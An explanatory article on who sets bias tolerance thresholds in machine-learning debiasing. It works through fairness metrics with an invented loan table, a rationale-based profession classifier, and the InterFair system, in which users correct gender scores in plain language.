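# Who sets the fairness threshold: user-specific bias tolerance in interactive debiasing of machine-learning outputs

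## What a bias tolerance threshold is and who usually sets it

Machine-learning models rank job applicants, score borrowers and guess people's professions from short biographies. They learn from past records, which reflect past discrimination. Debiasing means changing the data, the model or its outputs so that gender, race or some other characteristic has less influence on the result. It seldom removes the influence completely. Debiasing systems usually include a bias tolerance threshold, a number for how much influence, or how large a gap between groups, is acceptable, and a lower threshold is stricter.

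Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan and she thinks the refusal is biased. To check, somebody first has to decide which characteristics should not affect the decision, presumably gender but perhaps also her age, her postcode or whether she rents. Somebody also has to choose how to measure bias. The bank could compare approval rates for all men and women, compare rates only for those who would have repaid, or test whether the model would have approved her had she been a man, and these methods can give different answers. Finally, somebody has to decide how big a difference is too big, since some difference nearly always turns up by chance. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes the three choices as whom to protect, how to protect them and to what extent.

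A sensitive attribute is a characteristic whose influence on an output someone considers objectionable, so data alone cannot settle which attributes are sensitive. The law supplies part of the list (Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers age, gender and race, among others), and people may want to add to it. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) say that the list is "taken as a primitive", meaning that somebody must draw it up before the mathematics starts.

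It also matters who is choosing for whom. The user is the person who operates the system or reads its output, and the affected person is the one the output is about or whose chances it changes. Here, the user is the loan officer and the affected person is the applicant. They can be the same person, as when someone browses films a recommender picked for her, but in lending and hiring they usually are not.

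### Three metrics and one table of applicants

A fairness metric is a formula that measures one idea of fairness. Here, S is the sensitive attribute (0 for men, 1 for women), Ŷ is the model's decision (1 for approval), and Y is whether the applicant would repay a loan (1 for yes). P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

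P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, requires the model to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1)

Counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person's chance of approval would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

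P(Ŷ[S←s] = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ[S←s′] = 1 | X = x, S = s)

In the last formula, X is everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and Ŷ[S←s′] is the decision the model would have made if S had been s′.

The figures below are invented. They describe 200 applications that one model has decided.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 45 | 30 |
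| Approved, but would default | 5 | 15 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 50% | 45% |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 90% | 60% |

Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The model passes on demographic parity, where the gap is 50 − 45 = 5 points, but fails on equal opportunity, where it is 90 − 60 = 30 points. The approval rates are close only because the model approves 15 women who would not repay while turning down 20 who would. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity permits this kind of result, since a lender can pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. The approvals can also harm women in later decisions, because the women who default go into the next set of records as evidence against women.

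Trained classifiers show the same conflict. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) tracks one classifier as its decision cut-off rises. This cut-off is the score above which the classifier gives a positive answer, and it is different from the bias tolerance threshold. As it rose, the gap between groups in false positives shrank to almost nothing, while the gap in false negatives grew close to its maximum.

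Counterfactual fairness cannot be computed from the table alone because it requires a causal model. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A car insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. In the linear version of the example, adding race as an input makes the prices fair, because the model can then separate the preference for red cars that comes with aggression from the preference that does not. Deleting the sensitive attribute may therefore be the wrong fix. Changing only the gender or race field on a form is also not enough to test for counterfactual fairness, because the definition lets everything the attribute causes change with it.

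In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) call the true gap on a chosen metric ε and the tolerance ε₀. A gap with 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ is acceptable even when it is real, and one with ε > ε₀ is a violation. But ε has to be estimated from a sample. The 30-point gap in the table is large enough to be convincing, but the 5-point gap is weak evidence of a pass, because with 100 applicants in each group, a true gap of 15 points would produce an observed gap of 5 points or less somewhat under one time in ten. Tang and colleagues therefore build two tests. One limits the risk of declaring a violation where there is none, which suits a formal finding. The other accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real violations, which suits early warning. A bank and its customers could agree on a tolerance of 10 points and still disagree about which test to use.

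### What a strict threshold costs

The usual reason for not setting the tolerance at zero is that doing so would lower accuracy. A sensitive attribute is often entangled with information the task needs, so removing one removes some of the other. In *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, He, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a one-line biography of a man who is a congressman and good at singing. The word "congressman" reveals both his gender and his job, so if it is hidden, a program that guesses professions may well choose "singer". The loss of accuracy can be large. When He and colleagues tested an older method, which trains a model so that a second network has difficulty recovering gender from its internal representation, accuracy on professions fell from 81% to 36%.

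How much accuracy the bank loses by meeting a tolerance also depends on the metric. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women at the invented bank would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. The approval rates then differ by 20 points. To meet a 10-point tolerance on demographic parity, the bank must make at least ten decisions it knows are wrong, refusing men who would repay or approving women who would default. At a tolerance of zero it must make twenty, and accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. The perfect model already has no gap on equal opportunity, so the bank loses no accuracy under that metric. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of equal opportunity, which they proposed, because they think a prediction that matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory.

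Kusner and colleagues disagree, because they question how much accuracy is worth. If prejudiced employers keep some people out of work, and people out of work default on loans more often, then the defaults are real but still result from unfair treatment. A model that predicts them perfectly passes the unfairness on. Anyone who takes this view will be less concerned by a fall in accuracy, because accuracy is measured against outcomes that unfair treatment helped produce.

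There is a range of settings in between. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) frames this range as how much information relevant to both the task and the sensitive attribute a developer keeps. Its method finds the components of the data that carry this information, and its theory describes how prediction error and the gaps between groups change as the developer adds those components back. Setting a tolerance threshold means choosing a point on such a scale.

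Making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate, though. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied American property tax, for which local assessors estimate what each house would sell for, using 26 million sales from 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Assessors often work from sparse data, so their estimates drift toward the local average, and owners of cheap houses pay tax on more than their houses are worth. In simulated assessment models, adding property features usually improved accuracy, and accuracy and fairness gains coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here meant taxing cheap and expensive houses at the same rate, which is quite different from limiting the influence of gender or race. The existing assessments were also crude enough that both accuracy and fairness could improve. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off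 appears once the models are close to their best possible performance. This suggests that a developer who blames a fairness threshold for lost accuracy should first show that better data would not have improved both.

### Words, groups and offensiveness

Systems attach tolerance thresholds to quite different things, and a number from one cannot be carried over to another.

Some thresholds apply to single words. The profession classifier of He and colleagues scores every word of a biography for how strongly it reveals gender, and training penalises reliance on any word that scores above the threshold. Such a threshold can apply to one text about one person, without a second group for comparison.

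The 10-point threshold in the bank example limits a gap between groups, which exists only across a batch of decisions. Neither the loan officer who reads one refusal nor the woman who receives it can see that gap. Changing the threshold changes how the model treats everyone.

Other thresholds concern how offensive a text is. Microsoft's Azure AI services have filters that grade text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories, one of which is hate. The grade describes the text's content, not whether anybody's gender or race influenced a decision. But choosing which grades to block also means deciding what to tolerate, and readers have good reason to decide differently.

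### Who fixes the number

In practice, developers make all three choices, often by keeping a default setting. For example, IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* explains that AutoAI, a product that automates model building, can automatically detect sensitive attributes from a list that includes age, ethnicity, religion and pregnancy, though only if the data are in English. AutoAI measures bias by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If 80% of men's insurance claims are approved and 60% of women's, the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. This is below the default threshold of 0.80, so AutoAI reports bias. Developers can change each of these settings.

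Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, has a different preset. If a developer sets no bound, its training methods permit a difference of 0.01, or one percentage point, a default that Fairlearn attributes to "backwards compatibility". Fairlearn's *Reductions* explains that the bound limits how far each group may lie from the overall average, so two groups may differ from each other by up to twice as much. The approval rates in the first table have a ratio of 45/50 = 0.90, which is well above IBM's 0.80. But each group lies 2.5 points from the overall approval rate of 47.5%, more than double what Fairlearn would allow. IBM's preset is used to test a finished model, and Fairlearn's to constrain a model in training. Still, if a bank kept both defaults, its approval rates would pass IBM's test, while Fairlearn would try to reduce the difference during training.

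The presets follow convention. According to Luo and colleagues, experts commonly use either a minimum ratio of 80% or a maximum difference of 10 points. The 80% figure comes from American employment law, and Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* says developers often misapply it elsewhere. There is no universal standard to replace it, as *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) points out, and lay people differ from experts and from one another about what the number should be.

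A fairness threshold borrowed from another population can also be statistically unreliable. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities in which they knew whether a decision system was fair. Even a fair system will by chance give some people in minority areas worse results than comparable people elsewhere, and how often this happens depends on the city's geography. A threshold from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, where the intended rate was 5%. Setting a new threshold for each population brought the rate back to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then caught only 22.4% of unfair systems, down from an already low 27.4%.

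Jafta and colleagues propose standardising the procedure and letting the threshold vary. A regulator, with experts and affected people, declares who is comparable to whom and how much regional variation a fair system may show. An auditor then does the calculations. The declarations have to be made before anyone looks at the outcomes, because a person who chooses afterwards can tune the choice to get any verdict. This requirement is hard to meet in interactive debiasing, where a user may well look at an output, dislike it and then move the threshold.

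The default is the threshold and the list of sensitive attributes that apply when the user has chosen nothing. An override is a user's choice or feedback that replaces the default for that user or for a particular output. A floor is a minimum standard of fairness that no user's setting may weaken. Microsoft's filters have a similar structure, although they deal with harmful content. In Microsoft's published safety policies, the default for the category "Hate and Fairness" is medium severity, and customers can configure it. Customers need special approval from Microsoft to override or disable the default filter completely, so for most of them it works as a floor. These customers are mainly businesses that build products on the service, and the person who reads the text may have no control over the setting.

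Developers and legal custom normally set these thresholds. Whether an individual user may replace them seems to depend on who is affected. A woman who changes the threshold for her own film recommendations lives with the result herself, while a loan officer who loosens it changes a stranger's chances of getting a loan.

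## A profession classifier with one fixed tolerance

The profession classifier that He and colleagues built in 2022 has a bias tolerance threshold, A, which the developer sets before training. Adjustable fairness settings existed before A. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, cite work from 2011 that weighed fairness against accuracy. Unlike such a weight, which applies to a model as a whole, A applies to single words, so one can follow how changing it affects a particular sentence.

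### The biographies

Recruiters often read online biographies to work out people's professions. If a program does this for them, a person it misclassifies may never hear about a job.

The data come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent professions and removed the first sentence of each biography because it states the profession. They inferred gender from pronouns, which allows only two values, and they concede that this "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Their collection has 397,340 biographies, and the version used by He and colleagues has 393,423.

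Most of the professions have a large gender imbalance, which classifiers tend to exaggerate. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data. A simple classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly.

When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, the gaps between men and women shrank and accuracy hardly changed, but large gaps remained for some professions. A second classifier, trained to guess gender from the stripped text, was right about 68% of the time on a sample where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Words such as "husband" and "women" still indicated gender, and too many other words correlate with gender to delete them all. Somebody therefore has to decide which of these words the profession classifier may use.

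### How the classifier scores a word

He and colleagues use two extractors, neural networks that estimate the probability that each word in a biography belongs to a rationale, a short part of the text that is enough to support a prediction. The first extractor identifies the bias rationale, the words that reveal gender. They train it in advance and then freeze it. The second identifies the task rationale, the words that reveal the profession, and the classifier receives only the words it selects.

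Before any debiasing, the two rationales overlap heavily. From the task rationale alone, a classifier could name the profession with 80% accuracy. Another could name the gender with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect.)

The method turns each probability p into an energy:

e = −log(1 − p)

A word's energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor does not select it. A selection probability of 0.5 gives an energy of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.30 and 0.99 gives 4.61, so energy climbs steeply as selection becomes almost certain. He and colleagues also tried the plain probabilities, which gave lower accuracy and left more gender information in the rationale.

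Each word i now has a task energy, e_t(i), and a bias energy, e_b(i). The penalty for the word is:

D(i) = e_t(i) + (e_b(i) − A), if e_b(i) > A

D(i) = 0, otherwise

Training minimises the model's ordinary loss plus γ times the sum of these penalties, where γ is another number the developer picks. The penalty discourages the use of a word but does not forbid it, so a word above the threshold can stay in the task rationale if removing it would increase the ordinary loss by more than it would reduce the weighted penalty.

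### Four words and two thresholds

Suppose a nurse's biography contains the words "her", "midwifery", "patients" and "clinic". The probabilities below are invented. The two values of A correspond to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 that the bias extractor selects a word.

| Word | Task probability | Task energy | Bias probability | Bias energy | Penalty at A = 0.69 | Penalty at A = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
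| her | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| midwifery | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 2.66 | 0 |
| patients | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| clinic | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

At the stricter setting, the penalty for "midwifery" is 2.30 + (1.05 − 0.69) = 2.66. This is higher than the penalty for "her", although "her" reveals gender far more strongly, because the penalty includes the task energy and "midwifery" is the more useful word. At the looser setting, "midwifery" has no penalty.

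The change between the two is abrupt. With A at 1.05 the penalty on "midwifery" is zero, and with A at 1.04 it is 2.30 + 0.01 = 2.31. The size of the jump is the word's task energy, so the penalty jumps most for the most useful words. A developer can switch such a word on or off by moving A by a hundredth.

How far a word lies above A does not affect what the model learns. The bias extractor is frozen, so training cannot change e_b(i) − A and can reduce the penalty only by lowering the task energy. The penalty pushes that energy down equally for "midwifery", which is slightly above 0.69, and "her", which is far above it.

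Many people would want to treat these two words differently, because "midwifery" describes a qualification and "her" is irrelevant to nursing. Here, a value of A between 1.05 and 2.30 happens to penalise "her" but not "midwifery". If "midwifery" had revealed gender more strongly than "her", no value of A could have done this, because A separates words only by how strongly they reveal gender.

### The 2022 results

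He and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that reads the full text and with earlier debiasing methods. The last column of the table shows the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier recognises. This measure gives large gaps extra weight and is closely related to equal opportunity.

| Method | Accuracy | Gender F1 | Gap between men and women |
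|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no debiasing | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.184 |
| Threshold A | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.054 |
| Adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.057 |
| Null-space projection | 0.75 | not reported | 0.095 |

Adversarial training is the older method that, as noted earlier, loses accuracy. Null-space projection repeatedly removes whatever best predicts gender from the model's internal representation. The threshold method cut the gap from about 18 points to about 5 and lost less than two points of accuracy. Adversarial training reached nearly the same gap but lost far more accuracy.

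The fall in gender F1 from 0.98 to 0.38 is weaker evidence, though it looks just as impressive. He and colleagues ran a ready-made gender classifier on the words that the model still used. Random guessing would score roughly 0.5, so a score of 0.38 suggests that the classifier performed poorly on unfamiliar text with so many words removed. A classifier trained on such text might well recover more gender information, as the one De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on their stripped biographies did.

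He et al. varied A only on a second task, detecting toxic comments among 125,071 online comments that mention gender. With a target of selecting 70% of the words, the strictest of three values (A = 0.36) gave an F1 of 0.64 for toxicity and 0.28 for gender. The loosest (A = 1.20) gave 0.73 and 0.37, the figures reported in their main results. Someone more concerned about gender bias might reasonably have preferred the strictest value.

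The share of words selected mattered more than A. With a target of 50%, all three values of A gave a toxicity F1 between 0.62 and 0.65 and a gender F1 between 0.20 and 0.22, and the middle value, not the strictest, had the lowest gender score. A user who could adjust only A might tighten it and see no improvement.

### "Lip" and "homosexuals"

One comment in the toxicity data is about taking in refugees, but "only homosexuals, families and orphans". It continues, "One slip of the lip and its over." Before debiasing, the model treated both "lip" and "homosexuals" as signs of toxicity, and both words also pointed to gender ("lip" probably because of "lipstick"). After debiasing, the model still treated "homosexuals" as a sign of toxicity, but no longer "lip".

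He and colleagues consider this the fair result. They argue that a toxicity detector needs the word "homosexuals" because it often appears in homophobic comments. A moderator who wants to catch homophobic abuse may agree. A gay user whose harmless comments keep getting blocked probably would not, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors raise disproportionately many false alarms over words like "gay" and "homosexual". The threshold cannot settle this disagreement because it limits how much a word reveals about gender, while the gay user's complaint is about sexual orientation, which the bias extractor was not trained to detect.

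Some evidence suggests that people disagree systematically about such reasons. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023), 744 people from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, labelled short texts and marked the words that justified each label. The groups differed over the words even where they agreed on the label. The 16 language models in the study generally matched the choices of older and white annotators best, and larger models did not match people's choices better than smaller ones. The tasks involved sentiment and common-sense questions, so we can only guess how readers would divide over "homosexuals". But a developer who judges a model's rationales by her own sense of what is reasonable is probably applying the views of people like her.

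### Why one threshold does not fit

The threshold is part of the training objective, so changing it means training the model again, which took about eight hours on one graphics card in 2022. A user who dislikes one output can hardly retrain the model, and may not have the training data. He and colleagues also tried debiasing only at inference time, by preferring the words with the least bias energy. Accuracy fell to 70% and gender F1 was 0.45, both worse than with the penalty applied during training.

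One value of A also has to serve every purpose. A recruiter looking for surgeons wants to find the women the classifier misses and may not mind sifting out some wrong names. An economist counting professions across a million biographies needs accurate totals and may accept more reliance on gendered words. Neither could choose A sensibly from the number alone. The recruiter cares about a gap like the one between 71% and 54.5%, but no formula converts a limit on word energies into a limit on that gap, so the developer has to train the model and measure the result.

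The attribute is fixed even earlier than A. The bias extractor learns from biographies labeled male or female. A person who worries about race or age would need new labels and a new extractor before any threshold could help. The system also has no correct label for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

He and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal threshold would remove all biased words and might hurt accuracy considerably, which they call "a trade-off the end-user has to consider". Yet the end user of a finished classifier has no access to A. They also concede that their method can only shift weight to words already in the text. If a biography contains no neutral alternative to a gendered word, the method cannot add one, and complete debiasing then requires people to find it. In the meantime, they want the system to notify users whenever it relies on biased words, and they recommend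 that anyone who deploys it display the rationale so that people can check it.

In a follow-up paper, *InterFair*, three of the four researchers (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) argue that the right balance "varies between users" and let people correct the word scores themselves.

### What newer models change

The accuracy figures from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. The classifier was an LSTM trained on 255,710 labelled biographies. LSTMs are neural networks that read text one word at a time, and newer designs have largely replaced them. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task from a written instruction, with no labelled examples. Kher and colleagues gave 16 small open models a biography and the list of 28 professions, and the best was right 74.6% of the time. These models have at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so we can infer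 little from this result about how well the strongest models of 2026 could do. Majumder and colleagues raised an LSTM's accuracy to 84% by using even the much older GPT-3 to pick out the rationales.

Newer models still show a gender gap. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, on a smaller version of the biographies. Its accuracy was 71.5%, and the gap between men and women, measured as in the table above, was 25.6 points. The undebiased classifier of 2022 had a gap of 18.4 points, though on different test data. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into the same 270 biographies. The more feminine the name was, the less often the model correctly identified one occupation (a correlation of −0.55) and the more often it identified another (0.68).

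When Lin and colleagues instructed Llama 3.2 to be fair, its gap grew to 30.9 points. They cut the gap to 10.5 points and raised accuracy to 75% by finding the internal units that contributed most to differences between demographic groups and holding them at a constant value. This works on a finished model without retraining. But a developer still chooses what share of the units to fix and at what value, and a lay user would find those numbers even harder to judge than A.

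A user can also express a tolerance by choosing between finished models. Kher and colleagues score each model by its accuracy minus its gender gap, the difference between the professions it predicts for men and for women, multiplied by a weight λ that the user sets. When λ is below about 2.8, the most accurate of the 16 models scores highest. Above about 5.1, the highest-scoring model has a much smaller gap but gets only 28.7% of professions right. The gap also includes real differences in the jobs that men and women hold, so even a perfect classifier would have one.

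A language model can now supply the missing neutral wording, which He and colleagues thought would have to come from people. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus rewrite biographies of attorneys and paralegals so that each had a male and a female version. Their method runs the classifier on both versions and averages the outputs, without retraining it.

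They first tested this on models they had deliberately trained to associate gender with profession, using test data in which the association was reversed. They measured how often a model correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each profession, where guessing gives 0.5. In one training setup, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.93, almost level with models trained on balanced data. Ordinary models without the planted bias improved much less, from 0.76 to 0.79.

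This kind of rewriting changes names and pronouns but not the description of the work, so a word like "midwifery" would remain and could still reveal gender. Someone also has to specify the attribute and its possible values before the rewriting, just as He and colleagues had to choose gender before training their extractor.

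## Users correcting the profession classifier in plain language

The profession classifier applies the same bias tolerance to everyone, and changing it takes hours of retraining. *InterFair*, by three of the classifier's four creators, lets users correct the finished model instead. A user reads a prediction about one biography, types a comment such as "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name", and gets a new prediction. Majumder and colleagues presented a first version at a workshop in 2022 and published a revised version with more participants at a leading language-processing conference in December 2023.

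In the workshop version, Majumder and colleagues concede that the default threshold "may or may not reflect the true bias tolerance threshold of the user". To address this, they let the user override a single output by changing the scores that the system compares with the threshold, while the threshold itself stays the same.

### From a comment to a new prediction

The system takes a biography and a sensitive attribute, which was gender in all the experiments. The classifier is the LSTM from the previous section, already trained with a fixed threshold. It returns a profession and gives every word two scores between 0 and 1. The profession score estimates how much the word supports the prediction, and the gender score estimates how strongly the word reveals gender.

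The user then comments in ordinary English. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, reads the comment together with the biography and labels each word High, Low or NA. High means that the word's gender score should go up, Low that it should go down, and NA that it should stay the same. For the comment about Angela Lindvall's name, the correct labels are High for "Angela" and "Lindvall" and NA for everything else. In this comment the user doesn't ask for any change, so GPT-3 has to infer what they want.

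The system counts High as 1 and Low as 0 and blends this number with the old score b:

b_new = α × b_old + (1 − α) × b_user

The developer chooses α, which lies between 0 and 1. A lower α gives the user's opinion more weight.

Majumder and colleagues wanted users to separate gender from evidence about the job, but users can edit only the gender scores, so the system has to carry the change through to the profession scores. One of its two methods is a threshold rule that imitates the penalty used in training. If a word's new gender score is above the threshold, the system lowers the word's profession score. Otherwise, it leaves the profession score unchanged.

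The gradient method adjusts the classifier's hidden states, the lists of numbers an LSTM uses to represent a text while processing it. The system measures how far the new gender scores are from the old ones using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then calculates which small changes to the hidden states would reduce that difference, and makes them. This also changes the profession scores, which are computed from the hidden states. Because the method has no cut-off, a small correction should have a small effect, whereas under the threshold rule a penalty can appear or vanish all at once.

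Finally, the classifier predicts the profession again from the updated scores. Its weights stay frozen throughout, so the original model classifies the next biography.

### One comment, worked through

Suppose someone reads the nurse's biography from the previous section and comments that midwifery is a qualification and that pronouns have nothing to do with the job. The table uses the earlier invented probabilities as scores, with α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to the stricter of the two earlier values of A.

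| Word | Profession score | Gender score before | Label | Gender score after | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.20 | 0.90 | High | 0.95 | yes |
| midwifery | 0.90 | 0.65 | Low | 0.325 | no |
| patients | 0.80 | 0.40 | NA | 0.40 | no |
| clinic | 0.70 | 0.10 | NA | 0.10 | no |

Before the user's comment, "her" and "midwifery" were both above the threshold, so the rule would have penalised "midwifery", the most useful word in the text. After it, the rule penalises only "her".

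No value of A could keep "midwifery" in while removing "her" if "midwifery" revealed gender more strongly. A user's comment could, because it would lower even a gender score of 0.95 for "midwifery" to 0.475, which is low enough to keep the word in.

The outcome also depends on α, which determines how much a user's opinion counts. At α = 0.8, "midwifery" would fall only to 0.52, and the rule would penalise it despite the comment. The paper's main text gives no value for α.

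One of the conference's reviewers could not follow either update method after several readings and gave the paper the lowest mark for reproducibility. Majumder and colleagues promised to clarify, but the published description of each method is still only a few sentences long. It does not specify, for example, how much profession score a penalised word loses. In training, the penalty is always larger than the word's own task energy, so subtracting it would remove the word completely. But in the workshop version the threshold during feedback was zero, and nearly every word has a gender score above zero. Subtraction would then have removed almost every word from the classifier's input, so the system presumably applied a smaller reduction.

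Recording opinions as gender scores has a more basic problem. A gender score estimates how well a word predicts whether the person is a man or a woman. The reader who defended "midwifery" thought the word was relevant, without disputing that it predicts gender, but the system can record her view only by treating the word as less gendered than it is.

The two versions of the paper show how people might disagree about the word "model" in the biography of Angela Lindvall, who is a model. In the conference version, Majumder and colleagues recommend lowering the word's gender score. In the workshop version, a sample comment begins "Don't use model", and the word is rated High. Both comments are reasonable because the word names her job and also suggests that she is a woman.

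### Sentences or buttons

GPT-3 learned to label comments from a few examples in its prompt. When Majumder and colleagues tested it on 50 further comments, its accuracy was 46.5% with 5 examples and 71.9% with 20. It was more accurate on comments about one or two stretches of text (83.8%) than on those about three or more (60.1%), such as "Don't use model, no gendered names or pronouns". A wrong label can leave a score unchanged or move it opposite to the direction the user wanted.

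These error rates are out of date, since a model from 2026 would probably do far better than GPT-3. The workshop version used GPT-J, a smaller model, which reached only 57.1% with 20 examples.

A reviewer asked why users should write sentences, since clicking on a word and choosing High or Low would be quicker. Majumder and colleagues answered with two small pilot studies. In the first, five people with no machine-learning background tried both formats. They did not understand how changing the importance of individual words would reduce bias, and found it more natural to write sentences like "A person's name is unrelated to their profession." In the second, five people who had taken at least one relevant course had no difficulty with the buttons, and the results were similar to those from written feedback.

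Five people per group is very little evidence, but the lay participants' confusion is understandable. The reason they give in their sentence about names applies to every biography, while the buttons only let them judge one word at a time.

### Ten people and 500 biographies

The main study had ten English-speaking participants, evenly split by gender, who were aware of gender bias but had no formal training in machine learning. They practised on ten biographies and then worked with 500 others, though it is unclear whether each participant handled all 500.

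Participants worked towards one of two goals. In the constrained setup, they tried to remove as much gender information as possible from the words the classifier relied on, without changing its prediction. In the unconstrained setup, removing gender information was still the priority, but they could also change a prediction that seemed wrong.

| Setup | Method | Accuracy | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
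| No feedback | none | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| Constrained | threshold rule | 80.1% | 0.33 |
| Constrained | gradient | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Unconstrained | threshold rule | 83.9% | 0.38 |
| Unconstrained | gradient | 85.2% | 0.33 |

The finding in the constrained setup is the fall in gender F1, the gender detector's score. Majumder and colleagues describe the fall as 5 to 8%, meaning 0.05 to 0.08 on the F1 scale. Accuracy stayed constant by design, because participants were not allowed to change the predictions.

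This fall is hard to interpret because the detector was already scoring below chance before anyone gave feedback. Majumder and colleagues also do not report the gap in how often the classifier recognises men's and women's professions, although He and colleagues had measured it for the same kind of model. We therefore don't know whether the feedback helped the classifier identify more of the female surgeons it had missed.

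In the unconstrained setup, accuracy rose above the 81.1% of a classifier that reads the whole biography with no debiasing. Majumder and colleagues infer that people can separate gender from evidence about the job better than training can. But participants can often tell someone's job from the biography. If a prediction seemed wrong, they could keep adjusting the gender scores until a better one appeared, and accuracy would rise because they knew the answer. The study did not have people label the biographies without a model, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

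The gain of five percentage points is also modest, at about 25 of the 500 biographies. Majumder and colleagues give no error bars, but sampling error for an accuracy near 80% on 500 cases is about 3.5 points either way. Comparing the same biographies before and after feedback reduces the uncertainty in the gain.

According to the abstract, the unconstrained setup improves accuracy and reduces bias at the same time. That is true of the gradient method, but under the threshold rule gender F1 stayed at 0.38. The text also reports the lowest bias in the unconstrained setup, but the lowest figure in the table, 0.30, is for the constrained one. The mistake is probably in the text, because the same sentence includes a warning that the unconstrained setup can confuse users.

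After users gave feedback, the displayed words still reflected what the model relied on about as accurately as before. Majumder and colleagues measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed those words and when they kept only those words. Both measures stayed close to their original values.

### No evidence about differences between users

Majumder and colleagues built InterFair on the premise that the right balance between accuracy and bias varies from person to person. Their study cannot confirm this. They told every participant to minimise bias, so nobody had to decide how much bias was acceptable. They also pooled the results and did not report individual figures or any measure of agreement between participants.

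Every participant's work was also scored with the same gender detector. A participant who restored "midwifery" because she considered it a legitimate qualification would have made gender easier to guess and so worsened her score. This measure rewards strictness, regardless of how much bias a participant would tolerate.

A better test would be to ask participants beforehand which uses of gendered words they accept, and afterwards whether the corrected output matches their view. Researchers could also show each participant an output that someone else had corrected. If people were as satisfied with a stranger's corrections as with their own, one well-chosen default might be enough.

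Participants could not choose the sensitive attribute either. The blending formula does not refer to gender, so a user worried about age discrimination could perhaps ask for a High on the word "retired". But the system would not show her any age scores, and the study did not test such comments.

### A better model leaves less to correct

The reviewers also objected that the LSTM was old. Majumder and colleagues replied that large language models are too opaque for a user to change their rationales and be sure that the prediction depends on the change. During the review, they presented results with BERT, a newer kind of network.

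Their compromise was the version mentioned earlier, in which GPT-3 picks out the rationales and accuracy reaches 84% before any feedback. GPT-3 does not expose its hidden states, so this version could use only the threshold rule. After feedback, its accuracy and gender F1 did not differ significantly from those of the version without GPT-3 rationales.

Majumder and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter little if users can fix its output. The same result suggests that users can add little accuracy to a better model. With current models, the case for user feedback therefore probably depends less on correcting mistakes about professions than on whether people disagree about which reasons are acceptable. The study did not measure that disagreement.

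### Forgotten comments and hostile ones

InterFair does not carry feedback over from one biography to the next, so a user who thinks names should not influence the prediction has to write the same comment each time. Majumder and colleagues admit this could become tedious, but it also prevents a hostile user from affecting anyone else's session.

A user could easily give hostile feedback. In the worked example, writing that pronouns are fine would lower the score of "her" from 0.90 to 0.45, below the threshold. At α = 0.5, a Low rating exempts any word from the penalty, however strongly it reveals gender. A higher α could limit this. At α = 0.6, "her" would fall only to 0.54 and still be penalized, while "midwifery" would fall to 0.39 and no longer be penalized. Majumder and colleagues introduced α to smooth the scores and do not discuss using it to limit how far feedback can lower them.

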